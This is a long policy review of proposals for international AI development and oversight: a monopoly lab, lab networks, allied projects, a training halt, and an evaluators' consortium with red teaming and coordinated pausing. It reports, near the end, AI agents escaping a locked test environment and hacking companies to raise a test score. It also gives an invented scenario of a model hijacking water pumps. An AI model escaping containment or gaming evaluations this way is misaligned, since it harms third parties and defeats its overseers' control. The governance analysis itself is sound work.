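A monopoly might do poor research even if it were honest and nobody ever captured it. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves expect faster progress from a variety of groups, and the history of AI supports this view. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most researchers thought neural networks, the basis of today's models, were a dead end, but a few laboratories kept working on them. A single world authority at the time might well have funded other approaches.

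Forethought notes that competition also gives developers a reason to scrutinise one another's systems, and to publish safety research so as to look more responsible than their rivals. MAGIC's scientists could check their colleagues' work, but none of them would gain much from showing that the institution's whole approach was mistaken. Outsiders could not easily show this, because repeating an experiment above the moratorium threshold would be a crime.

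The public might also wait longer for the benefits of AI, because MAGIC would not have to compete for customers by offering better products at lower prices. Although Buterin worries about AI, he thinks that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which the gains far outweighed even the losses of the world wars. If every member government eventually relied on MAGIC's systems, an attacker who found a flaw in them could use it against all of those governments.

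Hausenloy and colleagues reply that narrower AI would remain open to competition. Outside researchers could also test many safety ideas on small models, which would preserve some of the variety. But these points help less with general-purpose systems, where competition would be allowed only below a steadily falling cap.

One reply to the concern about losing competition is that competition makes developers careless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of firms that choose between speed and safety. In the model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

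A simple example with invented numbers shows how racing to build AGI can be rational for each firm. Suppose two firms could build AGI, and it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 80 − 200 = −120, while a firm that stands aside as its rival builds AGI can expect −200. Each firm would rather win than lose, so both race, although both would be better off if nobody built AGI, since their payoffs would then be zero.

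MAGIC would end that race by leaving only one developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, and mechanisms that let firms commit to restraint can each improve welfare, but only in some circumstances. Forethought thinks governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies, and adds that teams inside a single project might race each other anyway. Regulation would be harder between the United States and China, where a joint laboratory would help most.

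### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio proposed a less centralised institution in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a month before the MAGIC paper. It would be a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide much of the money, but none would control the network. The laboratories would build AI to defend people against "rogue" AI that had escaped human control. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and possibly pool their computing power. Its rules would forbid using the work for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would keep dangerous findings within the network and share safe applications, such as those in medicine, with companies and universities.

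Hausenloy and colleagues cite other writing by Bengio when they suggest a small network as a fallback for MAGIC, but Bengio did not ask for a monopoly. He expected regulation to be imperfect or late and wanted the laboratories as a "Plan B". In his proposal, companies could keep developing AI under whatever rules governments made.

He wanted several laboratories because any one of them might fail. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could respond with systems of similar strength. Independent groups would also try different approaches and compete a little, while sharing their results.

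Whether a network of laboratories is safer than a single one depends on whether the other laboratories could contain a failure at one. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of being captured. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one is captured rises from 5% to 23%, while the chance that all five are captured is about one in three million. The network is therefore far safer than a single laboratory if the other four can restrain a captured one, but more than four times as dangerous if one captured laboratory is enough for a catastrophe.

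Bengio argues that the laboratories would share their progress, so a rogue system would face several good ones at least as capable. That might not be enough if attack proves easier than defence, or if a captured laboratory quietly stops sharing and pulls ahead. The laboratories might also fail together, because exchanging methods and models can spread a hidden flaw.

The restriction to democracies is also a limitation, because a network without China could not end a race with China. Bengio may still be right that authoritarian governments make worse decisions about dangerous technology because nobody can check them. He also continues to worry about concentrated power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists it as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, along with destruction by weak actors and the loss of control to rogue AI.

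### What a charter could change

A better charter could supply many of the missing rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written for an American project, recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. The project would also have a plan for responding to an attempted power grab by its own members. Forethought would add oversight by legislatures and courts, and limits on what any official can decide alone. MAGIC could adopt most of this, but the American board would get its authority from Congress, and no world legislature exists to grant MAGIC the same authority. Later plans for joint projects cover voting and ownership in more detail.

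A charter could also give staff the right to report abuses to inspectors from any member state, which would remedy the worst effect of the secrecy rules. It could let several companies sell access to MAGIC's models, as Forethought suggests for a national project. The public would then get some of the benefits of competition in price and service, though all the products would depend on the same models.

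One technical protection would be a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. If every member government kept a copy of the fingerprint, MAGIC's leaders could not tamper with the model unnoticed, and no government would need to hold the model itself. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty added during training. To prevent that, MAGIC would need different teams to control different stages of the work, and several people to review all the code.

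Other objections apply to any monopoly, even one with a good charter. Forethought argues that checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to satisfy its customers to survive. A project's leaders can reverse its policies. Forethought finds no plan that comes close to ensuring that a centralised project would respect its checks once it had become very powerful. In MAGIC's early years, members could send in the police or cut off the electricity, but both measures might fail if its systems became as powerful as its founders expect.

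A charter also cannot create an independent rival with equal knowledge. An internal team that looks for errors would use MAGIC's models and depend on MAGIC for its pay. Members could license a second developer to check the first, but then MAGIC would no longer be a monopoly, and the two developers might start to race.

Members could, however, set a compute ceiling, like the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in Tolga Bilge's treaty, to limit what anyone would gain by capturing MAGIC. They could enforce the ceiling from outside by controlling how many chips they deliver. With 2,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, a rogue director would need about a year to reach the ceiling, which would give inspectors some time to notice.

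## Later designs for a joint project

Several later plans supply rules that MAGIC lacked, and most also change who joins and what members give up. Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that projects called a "CERN for AI" can differ in whether they absorb private AI development or work alongside it, and in the order of their steps. Two plans with that name may therefore lead to very different results.

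Of the later designs, *A Narrow Path* (2024) is the closest to MAGIC. Miotti was its lead author (Wood 2024, *The Narrow Path questions and answers*). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western companies train frontier AI together. The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues would first halt large training runs and leave any joint project for later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by democracies.

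| Plan | Members | Rival projects | Who decides | When building starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Not specified | At once, with safer designs |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Many states, including rivals | Illegal | An international commission | After national bans and a treaty |
| Belfield (2024) | The United States, its allies and companies | Legal, but last in line for new chips | The US government, after consulting allies | With a pilot on the next generation of chips |
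| Scher and colleagues (2025) | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | A council that starts with the United States and China | Perhaps decades later, if at all |
| Forethought (2026) | Nine founders, and others that buy shares | Need permission above 10^27 FLOP | The United States on most matters | Fairly soon, with larger training runs |

### A twenty-year ban

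*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undermine those laws. The institutions include a commission, a tribunal and a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the third, scientists lay the foundations for much more powerful AI that people can control, including engineering methods that make a system safe by design, and a way to measure intelligence.

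GUARD closely resembles MAGIC, since it would also make rival projects illegal. The tribunal would give members a place to bring complaints, which MAGIC did not. The timetable is also more realistic than the twelve months Miotti originally allowed for a treaty, and it allows decades for the scientific work.

*A Narrow Path* also forbids some kinds of AI directly, including AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of the computer environment meant to contain it. Unlike the compute cap, these bans would not weaken as training methods improve, but officials would have to judge what a system can do, which is harder than counting operations. The ban on AI that improves other AI covers "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. That excludes most ordinary software but includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system,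 so companies could no longer use their models to help build the next ones.

National regulators would issue licences, and *A Narrow Path* calls for them to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local detours on a narrow path* argues, with examples from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy, that China's political system is unlikely to provide this. Regulators' independence is also uncertain in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed members of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. A treaty would be more robust if it relied on inspections by rival states, as the MIRI agreement does, because each side has its own reasons to inspect thoroughly.

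### The case for an alliance of democracies

Forethought compares its project with three alternatives. A project run only by the US government would involve less bureaucracy, but could leave one country, or one president, in control of superintelligence. Regulated private companies would probably innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would race one another and might guard their models less well. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible, require more concessions to authoritarian states and risk stalemate in the Security Council.

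One argument for a coalition is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting absolute power, the chance that at least five of them did would be about one in 1,100. But this argument holds only if the nine have roughly equal votes. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the vote, so the American president would decide every ordinary question.

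Belfield ranks an allied project against a private one and a national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. Ranks do not show how large the differences are, and last place on feasibility could outweigh everything else. The ranking also leaves out a halt, which MIRI prefers.

Forethought's support is tentative. Its researchers had earlier leaned against a single Western project, and in a footnote to its *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant since writing the plan. This is partly because the author now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of keeping AI under control.

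### Votes, keys and kill switches

Forethought bases its design on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a share of about 61% and later accepted a smaller one under the permanent agreement.

The nine founders of the AI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight would share 15%. Countries that respect the limits on training would get 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

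Votes would match ownership shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. In the earlier payoff example, the United States' share of the gains would satisfy a leader with an even chance of winning the race, but an equal share under MAGIC would not.

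The two-thirds vote may not restrain the United States, because companies can buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone unless the treaty fixed its voting power separately. The only remaining check would be the founders' consent, a condition that Forethought's draft treaty text omits. Canadian or Japanese negotiators should insist on restoring it.

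Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine could use kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and split the key so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock a model.

Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The project would hide the key, which is a number, as the starting height of a curve (a polynomial of degree five) and give each founder one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, because a curve with any starting height can be drawn through five points. The mathematics is sound, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled the data centre might be able to copy the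 model once the founders had agreed to use it.

The kill switches would let a cautious member stop a dangerous training run without winning a vote, but they would also let any member demand concessions by threatening to use them. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation hold most of the world's frontier computing power, while states keep the means to halt its work, in extreme cases by acting alone. This would make the organisation harder to capture, but a state could also threaten to halt the work merely because it was losing an argument.

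Belfield expects the United States to reject formal voting, since it could lead to gridlock or to the Americans being outvoted. The US government would make the decisions and consult its allies, who could withdraw if they were unhappy. In Belfield's own account of the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally that leaves an AI project may likewise have already given away everything it had to bargain with.

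### Chips instead of a ban

MAGIC would outlaw rival training runs, whereas Belfield's proposal would only make the best chips harder for rivals to get. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them in a pilot project to train one frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after the run. If this went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster, and then another, much as CERN built one accelerator after another. Later, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. The partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed companies in member countries.

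This would be much easier to start than MAGIC. No law would force companies to close projects, and governments could stop after the pilot, before committing fully. Licensed companies could also adapt the finished model and sell access to it, which would preserve some competition. But Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with paying allies and which is notorious for delays and rising costs.

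Priority for new chips would not fully hold back rivals, however. If each generation trains models 2.5 times as fast as the one before, a rival could keep up by running 2.5 times as many old chips, provided it could pay for the extra electricity. The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous clusters. Belfield thinks a training run of 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030 and would require tens of millions of H100s and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield accepts that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such clusters unnecessary.

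Forethought's proposal does restrict rivals, but only above 10^27 FLOP of training compute, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold. A company running 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would take about nine and a half months to reach that limit. Members could train larger models with the project's permission if inspectors confirmed that the models were not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Companies would give up far less than under MAGIC, but if supporters of a 10^24 cap are right about the danger, this limit would still allow most of the dangerous training.

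### China outside the project

Forethought would let China buy shares but not be a founder, because it presumes the United States would not accept China as one. It would exclude Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, from the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Belfield includes Taiwan but excludes China because the risk of espionage would be too high.

A country that stayed out of Forethought's project but respected the training limit would be "in good standing". It could trade in AI products and buy restricted access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also receive part of the 10% stake. The project would divide half of that stake equally among countries and half by population, so China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1%. In return, China would have to stop its own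 frontier training and trust a rival that controlled the technology to keep its promise about sovereignty.

Belfield hopes to reassure China with inspections and edited test results, and argues that a government could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if it had to persuade its allies first. This might help a little, but China would still see its strongest competitors combining their money and chips. Forethought wants training runs three or even ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gains a long enough lead to slow down later. Chinese leaders would see the larger runs first and would have to trust that the project would slow down afterward.

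The precedents give reason for doubt. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which proposes another joint laboratory, is inspired by the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place nuclear development under an international authority. The paper says the plan nearly achieved its goals, but this overstates how close it came. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China would have to accept much the same sequence under an allied AI project.

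### A halt with no laboratory

Under the MIRI agreement, China and the United States would lead from the start as the first members of the Executive Council, and other states with power over AI development could join them later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

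Without a joint laboratory, nobody could capture a monopoly on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject joint development for now because an international body would know no better than a company how to control such a system. They suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had solved AI control problems consistently for several years and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Another possible condition is a cautious, globally monitored development project, so something like MAGIC could return, perhaps decades later.

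Scher and colleagues disagree with Forethought largely about how long the safety research will take. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time would be hugely valuable, because by then AI systems could do much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, and that anything strong enough may be too dangerous to rely on. An allied project with a large lead could pause for a few months at the right moment, but no lead will last long enough if the research takes decades.

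A halt offers its members less than MAGIC would. They could keep using existing AI and run chips under supervision, but they would get no joint discoveries, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Members would be accepting these losses almost entirely to lower risk. States that stayed out would lose the right to own advanced AI chips.

MIRI argues that a halt could work without every country taking part if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This gives the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan a strong bargaining position, yet none of them would have a seat on the council at first. They could reasonably ask for one before helping to enforce its rules.

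Critics also complain that the agreement has no exit plan. A commenter on *New report*, a forum post about the agreement, replies that its governing body could change the rules. But being able to change the rules doesn't settle when to change them, and either of the council's two members could presumably block a change.

MIRI suggests a smaller first step, an "off switch". Governments would build the monitoring systems, laws and institutions needed for a halt without yet ordering one. States that disagree about the danger could still support this, and any joint project with a ban on rival projects would need the same arrangements.

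### Proposals from 2026

The heads of AI companies have moved closer to the idea of a joint project, though mostly by asking for oversight. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one, and that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approached, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). MAGIC's treaty was supposed to secure the agreement that he set as a condition.

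In May, OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. In July, Altman proposed an international mechanism to govern the laboratories and restrain unsafe racing, citing aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The companies would keep building AI under this scheme.

The United States began a large national project, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and the White House compared it to the Manhattan Project. In *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*, the German AI professor Holger Hoos and others call for a multinational effort instead, so that AI for science does not depend on the United States or China.

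Other countries are pooling their efforts, mainly to catch up. Hogg (2026) describes an alliance between the Canadian and German governments in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*. India's BharatGen joined a coalition to develop frontier AI, according to *AI Alliance Advances Project Tapestry* (2026). On 3 December, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported an agreement whose stated purpose was to "win the AI race".

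*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) sets out how countries other than the United States and China could compete in AI. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries, and a joint project might attract some of them. Its members would share specialised data and the cost of pretraining, and would bet on research that does not require matching the leaders' scale.

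A project of this kind includes no ban and would add another competitor to the race. It could still help bring about an allied project. Forethought expects a few smaller democracies to unite first and then negotiate with Washington. One of their threats would be to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that broke Boeing's dominance in airliners, and this threat would be more convincing if they had already started building it.

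## How the evaluators' consortium would test AI systems

Every joint project described so far would need someone to test the systems it built. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead proposed a consortium that would test AI systems and leave companies to build them. It would have to start with the six testers they listed in September 2023.

| Organisation | What it tested for | Known partners |
|---|---|---|
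| Alignment Research Center | Self-copying, deception | Anthropic, OpenAI, the British government's AI taskforce |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Unknown |
| Palisade Research | Cyberattacks, self-copying | Unknown |
| RAND Corporation | Biological and cyber risks | The British government's AI taskforce |
| Scale AI | Factual accuracy, reasoning, responsibility | Unknown |
| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Deception, a model's awareness of its situation | Unknown |

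Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit only RAND with a strong record of objective research. They write that the other testers had strong ties to the laboratories whose systems they examined, although they list a laboratory as a partner for only one, the Alignment Research Center. Their complaint seems to be mostly about personal connections, which they admit are hard to avoid when so few people have the skills. Knowing somebody inside a laboratory helped a great deal to get access, because OpenAI chose outside researchers by an opaque process and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no access programme at all.

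With nobody dividing up the work, some dangers could also get too much attention and others none. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that it would be wasteful if half the testers studied deception while none studied, for example, how AI might concentrate power. Three of the six testers they list studied deception, and none was listed as focusing on concentration of power. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, but in 2023 the repetition was unplanned.

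They also feared that developers would shop around for lenient testers. If the law required a certificate from an approved tester before release, a lenient tester would sell the same certificate as a strict one with less trouble, and would win more customers. Lenient testers would rarely find problems, which would make strict testing seem unnecessary. Countries could compete for AI companies in the same way. Without common standards, it would be hard to expose a lenient tester. Testers also had no forum where they could warn one another about a dangerous model, and nobody had settled what should happen if a tester found something alarming.

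The consortium would aim to address these complaints by acting as an intermediary between developers, testers and governments (including after a bad test result), setting standards quickly, and advising regulators.

An intermediary would greatly reduce communication. With ten developers, six testers and ten regulators, 220 pairs from different groups might need to deal with each other, but there would be only 26 links if everyone dealt with the intermediary instead. However, the intermediary could become a bottleneck, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that an extra layer might make coordination harder.

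### Anthropic's safety levels

The proposal uses the AI Safety Levels from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published a month earlier (Anthropic, 2023), to define what testers should look for.

A level 1 system obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's examples of level 1 systems were a chess program and a language model from 2018. A level 2 system shows early signs of dangerous ability. It might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A level 3 system would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could complete half of a set of tasks that test whether it can copy itself and operate without human help.

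Each level requires stronger precautions than the one below. Anthropic promised to store a level 3 model so securely that criminals would be unlikely to steal it, and not to release it until expert attackers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. A model also counts as level 3 if further work could bring it to that level for less than 1% of what it cost to train. Anthropic included this rule because a thief could remove a model's safeguards for about that much.

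A model can change level partway through training, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is roughly the training compute that older methods would have needed to produce the same model. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning point just after passing a test. By the next test, its effective compute would have quadrupled, and it could still grow by 50% before reaching the danger point.

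The sixfold margin was partly a guess. Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 note, kept in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not designed its tests in one field to provide the margin and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Anthropic had also promised to test every three months, whether or not a model had grown, to catch better ways of using it. It extended this interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

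### From application to recommendation

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a new system. The consortium would classify the planned system as *frontier* or *fringe*, mainly by its scale. A frontier system is large enough that it might have abilities no earlier system had. A fringe system is still advanced, but at a level that testers already understand.

Testers would examine a frontier system throughout its training. Much of this would be red teaming, in which people try to make a system do something dangerous. The testers would look for warning signs of the next safety level and for dangers that nobody had predicted. A fringe system would undergo established tests that were just as strict, but without the open-ended search for new dangers. Commercial firms such as Scale AI could run these tests and might eventually automate them, which would free the best testers for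 frontier systems.

The consortium, not the developer, would choose who tests each frontier system and would divide the work according to each tester's strengths. Panels of experts with no conflict of interest would accredit testers for particular kinds of danger, perhaps starting with biological risks, cyber risks and ethical concerns. They would award a limited number of certificates for each kind, so testers would have to compete by improving their methods. Every tester would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the system. The consortium might conceal the testers' names from the developer so that testers could recommend rejection without fear of losing future work, but the developer could probably guess who they were in such a small field.

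Having several testers check for the same danger would catch more problems. If each tester has a 30% chance of missing a danger, three independent testers would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of rejecting a safe system, and one rejection is enough to stop it, the three would stop about 27% of safe systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain how the consortium would settle conflicting recommendations, so it is unclear how often either mistake would occur. Both figures also assume that the testers are independent, and three teams that learned the same methods from the same laboratory would probably miss the same things.

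Accrediting a red team is harder than accrediting most laboratories. The proposal is partly modeled on the Geosynthetic Institute, which accredits laboratories that test the fabrics engineers bury in soil for drainage and support. These laboratories can show they are competent by measuring a fabric whose strength is already known. A red team searches for unknown dangers, so there is no correct answer to check its findings against, a problem that Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The consortium could hide a flaw in a practice AI model and see which teams found it, but that would only measure how well they find flaws that someone has already thought of.

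### Regulatory markets with an extra layer

The consortium's accreditation scheme builds on an idea by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate. They first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry bodies have the skill, but voters cannot hold them responsible for choices about what is fair or how much risk is acceptable.

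In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose the cheapest or most efficient and switch if it is unhappy. Companies should gain nothing by choosing a lax regulator, because the government checks the results and can revoke that regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which companies deserve a licence. At first they would apply a general principle, such as whether a company's work justifies high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. They would set more exact requirements as they gained experience.

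The market could also operate across borders without a treaty. Each country would license only the private regulators it trusted, and a developer could hire one licensed in all the countries where it wanted to sell. This would be much easier to start than MAGIC because the United States and China would not have to agree on technical standards.

Checking results works well when failures are common. For example, a government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and see which regulator's clients have too many. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because even ten years without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 26%. The experts would therefore have to judge the testers' methods, which would require much the same rare skills as the testers have.

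Hadfield and Clark would put one private regulator between the government and the developer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would put two bodies there, with governments relying on the consortium to accredit testers, who would then examine developers. If the consortium also assigned the testers, developers could not shop for a lenient one, but they also could not leave a slow or incompetent one. The consortium would therefore have to notice poor work itself.

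Governments would give the arrangement legal force by requiring accredited tests before release, possibly by several testers for each model. Because the consortium's procedure for frontier systems begins before training, regulators would need a second rule requiring applications at that stage.

### Coordinated pausing

An alarming result might also concern other companies, because their models could have the same dangerous ability. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this called coordinated pausing. As described by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

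Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a developer stop.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Collective agreement | It has made a promise to its competitors | The promise may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if an auditor finds a danger in any participant's model | Every participant must trust the same auditor |
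| Legal duty | The law requires tests and a pause | The law covers only the countries that pass it |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' plan is closest to the version with a shared auditor, except that many testers would report to one central body. They also want a coordinated response to risk to include measures besides pausing, such as restrictions on how people may use a model.

American competition law complicates coordinated pausing. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A second article in Lawfare calls coordinated pausing a hard case. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe legally because it has made no agreement, but its rivals can't be sure it will pause. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with one another. *Response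 to Coordinated Pausing*, an online commentary on their paper, objects that a developer could then easily break its commitment. The commentary prefers an industry body that could suspend a member for refusing to pause. The consortium could be that body if developers valued membership enough to fear losing it.

Since 2023, developers have become more openly interested in pausing together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer promises that the company will meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what others do. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a global mechanism for coordinated pauses. The 2023 proposal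 had already identified the need for such coordination. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, although their statement does not ask for a pause.

### An invented system called Meridian

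Suppose the largest system that testers have examined took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A company applies to train a system called Meridian with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times as much. The consortium classifies Meridian as a frontier system and assigns six teams to test it, two each for biological risks, cyberattacks and self-copying. The company has 20,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, so training will take about 231 days.

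The teams run a full set of tests on day 14, at 10^25 FLOP, and find nothing worrying. They plan the next set for day 58, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That day, one of the cyber teams finds that Meridian can break into a simulated water company's network and take over its pumps without human help. No standard test covers this ability, and the team found it only because its members were free to experiment.

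The second cyber team takes two weeks to confirm the result, while training continues. If Meridian passed the warning point just after the first tests, it could reach the danger point at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 87. The consortium has the confirmation 15 days before then. If the second team had needed five weeks, the order to stop might have come too late. Pausing first and checking afterwards would have been safer, but then every false alarm would stop a training run.

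On day 72 the company pauses. The consortium warns the other testers and developers, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. One rival, whose model has reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP, pauses too. Another has reached only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and argues that its model is too small to have the same ability. Somebody has to decide what counts as a similar model, and that decision will be contentious because the smaller rival could use the pause to catch up.

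At $3 an hour for each chip, a month's pause would leave Meridian's developer paying $43m for chips that are not training the model. The real cost might be lower, because the company could use the chips to serve customers. The developer spends the month training Meridian to refuse such requests and building a system to detect attacks. The two cyber teams try again, fail to get the model to attack the network, and recommend that training resume.

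The consortium adds the water company test to its standards. Later, when it recognises a new safety level, systems of the old frontier size become fringe systems. They no longer need continuous red teaming, but their routine examination now includes the water company test. The most attractive feature of the design is that each unexpected finding in frontier systems would improve the tests for less advanced ones.

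A consortium that asked several teams to provoke dangerous behaviour in the strongest models would need safety standards for the tests themselves, because real tests can go wrong in ways that Meridian's did not. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

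### Where the procedure breaks down

Sorting systems by scale is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. But this approach has the same weakness as a fixed compute cap. As training methods improve, a developer could match an old frontier system with much less compute, and the consortium would classify the new system as fringe unless it had lowered the threshold. Effective compute would correct for better methods, but nobody can measure it until training is under way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would update the criteria often and consider factors besides scale, but they don't explain how to predict a planned system's abilities.

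Further training could also move a finished model into a more dangerous class. Meridian's chips would cost about $330m for the whole run, and 1% of that is about $3.3m, which many companies could afford. The proposal leaves open whether a model adapted from a frontier system counts as frontier or fringe.

Dividing systems into frontier and fringe would have saved little work at first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that in 2023 every system at Anthropic's level 2 or above would be frontier, and that fringe systems come from level 1. But level 1 contains only systems that Anthropic considered obviously incapable of causing a catastrophe. Almost every model that might have needed tests for catastrophic dangers would therefore have been a frontier system and needed the scarcest testers.

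Relief would have come only when frontier models reached level 3, a point that proved hard to identify. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, but could not be sure whether some models that came close to its thresholds had crossed them (Anthropic, 2026). One large laboratory trial of biological risks took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Anthropic now recommends that developers argue that a system is safe instead of assigning it a level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's original policy. A consortium would now have to reconcile these frameworks or write its own levels.

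The procedure also depends on developers applying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want the consortium to be able to test open-source projects, but they leave it to others to find developers who do not apply. They mention rogue states and open-source groups as examples, and hope that governments will learn to monitor computing power. The consortium would therefore need at least part of the inspection system that MAGIC requires, though without the ban. Testing before release matters even more for models that anyone can download, because pausing a release later would not remove the copies people already have.

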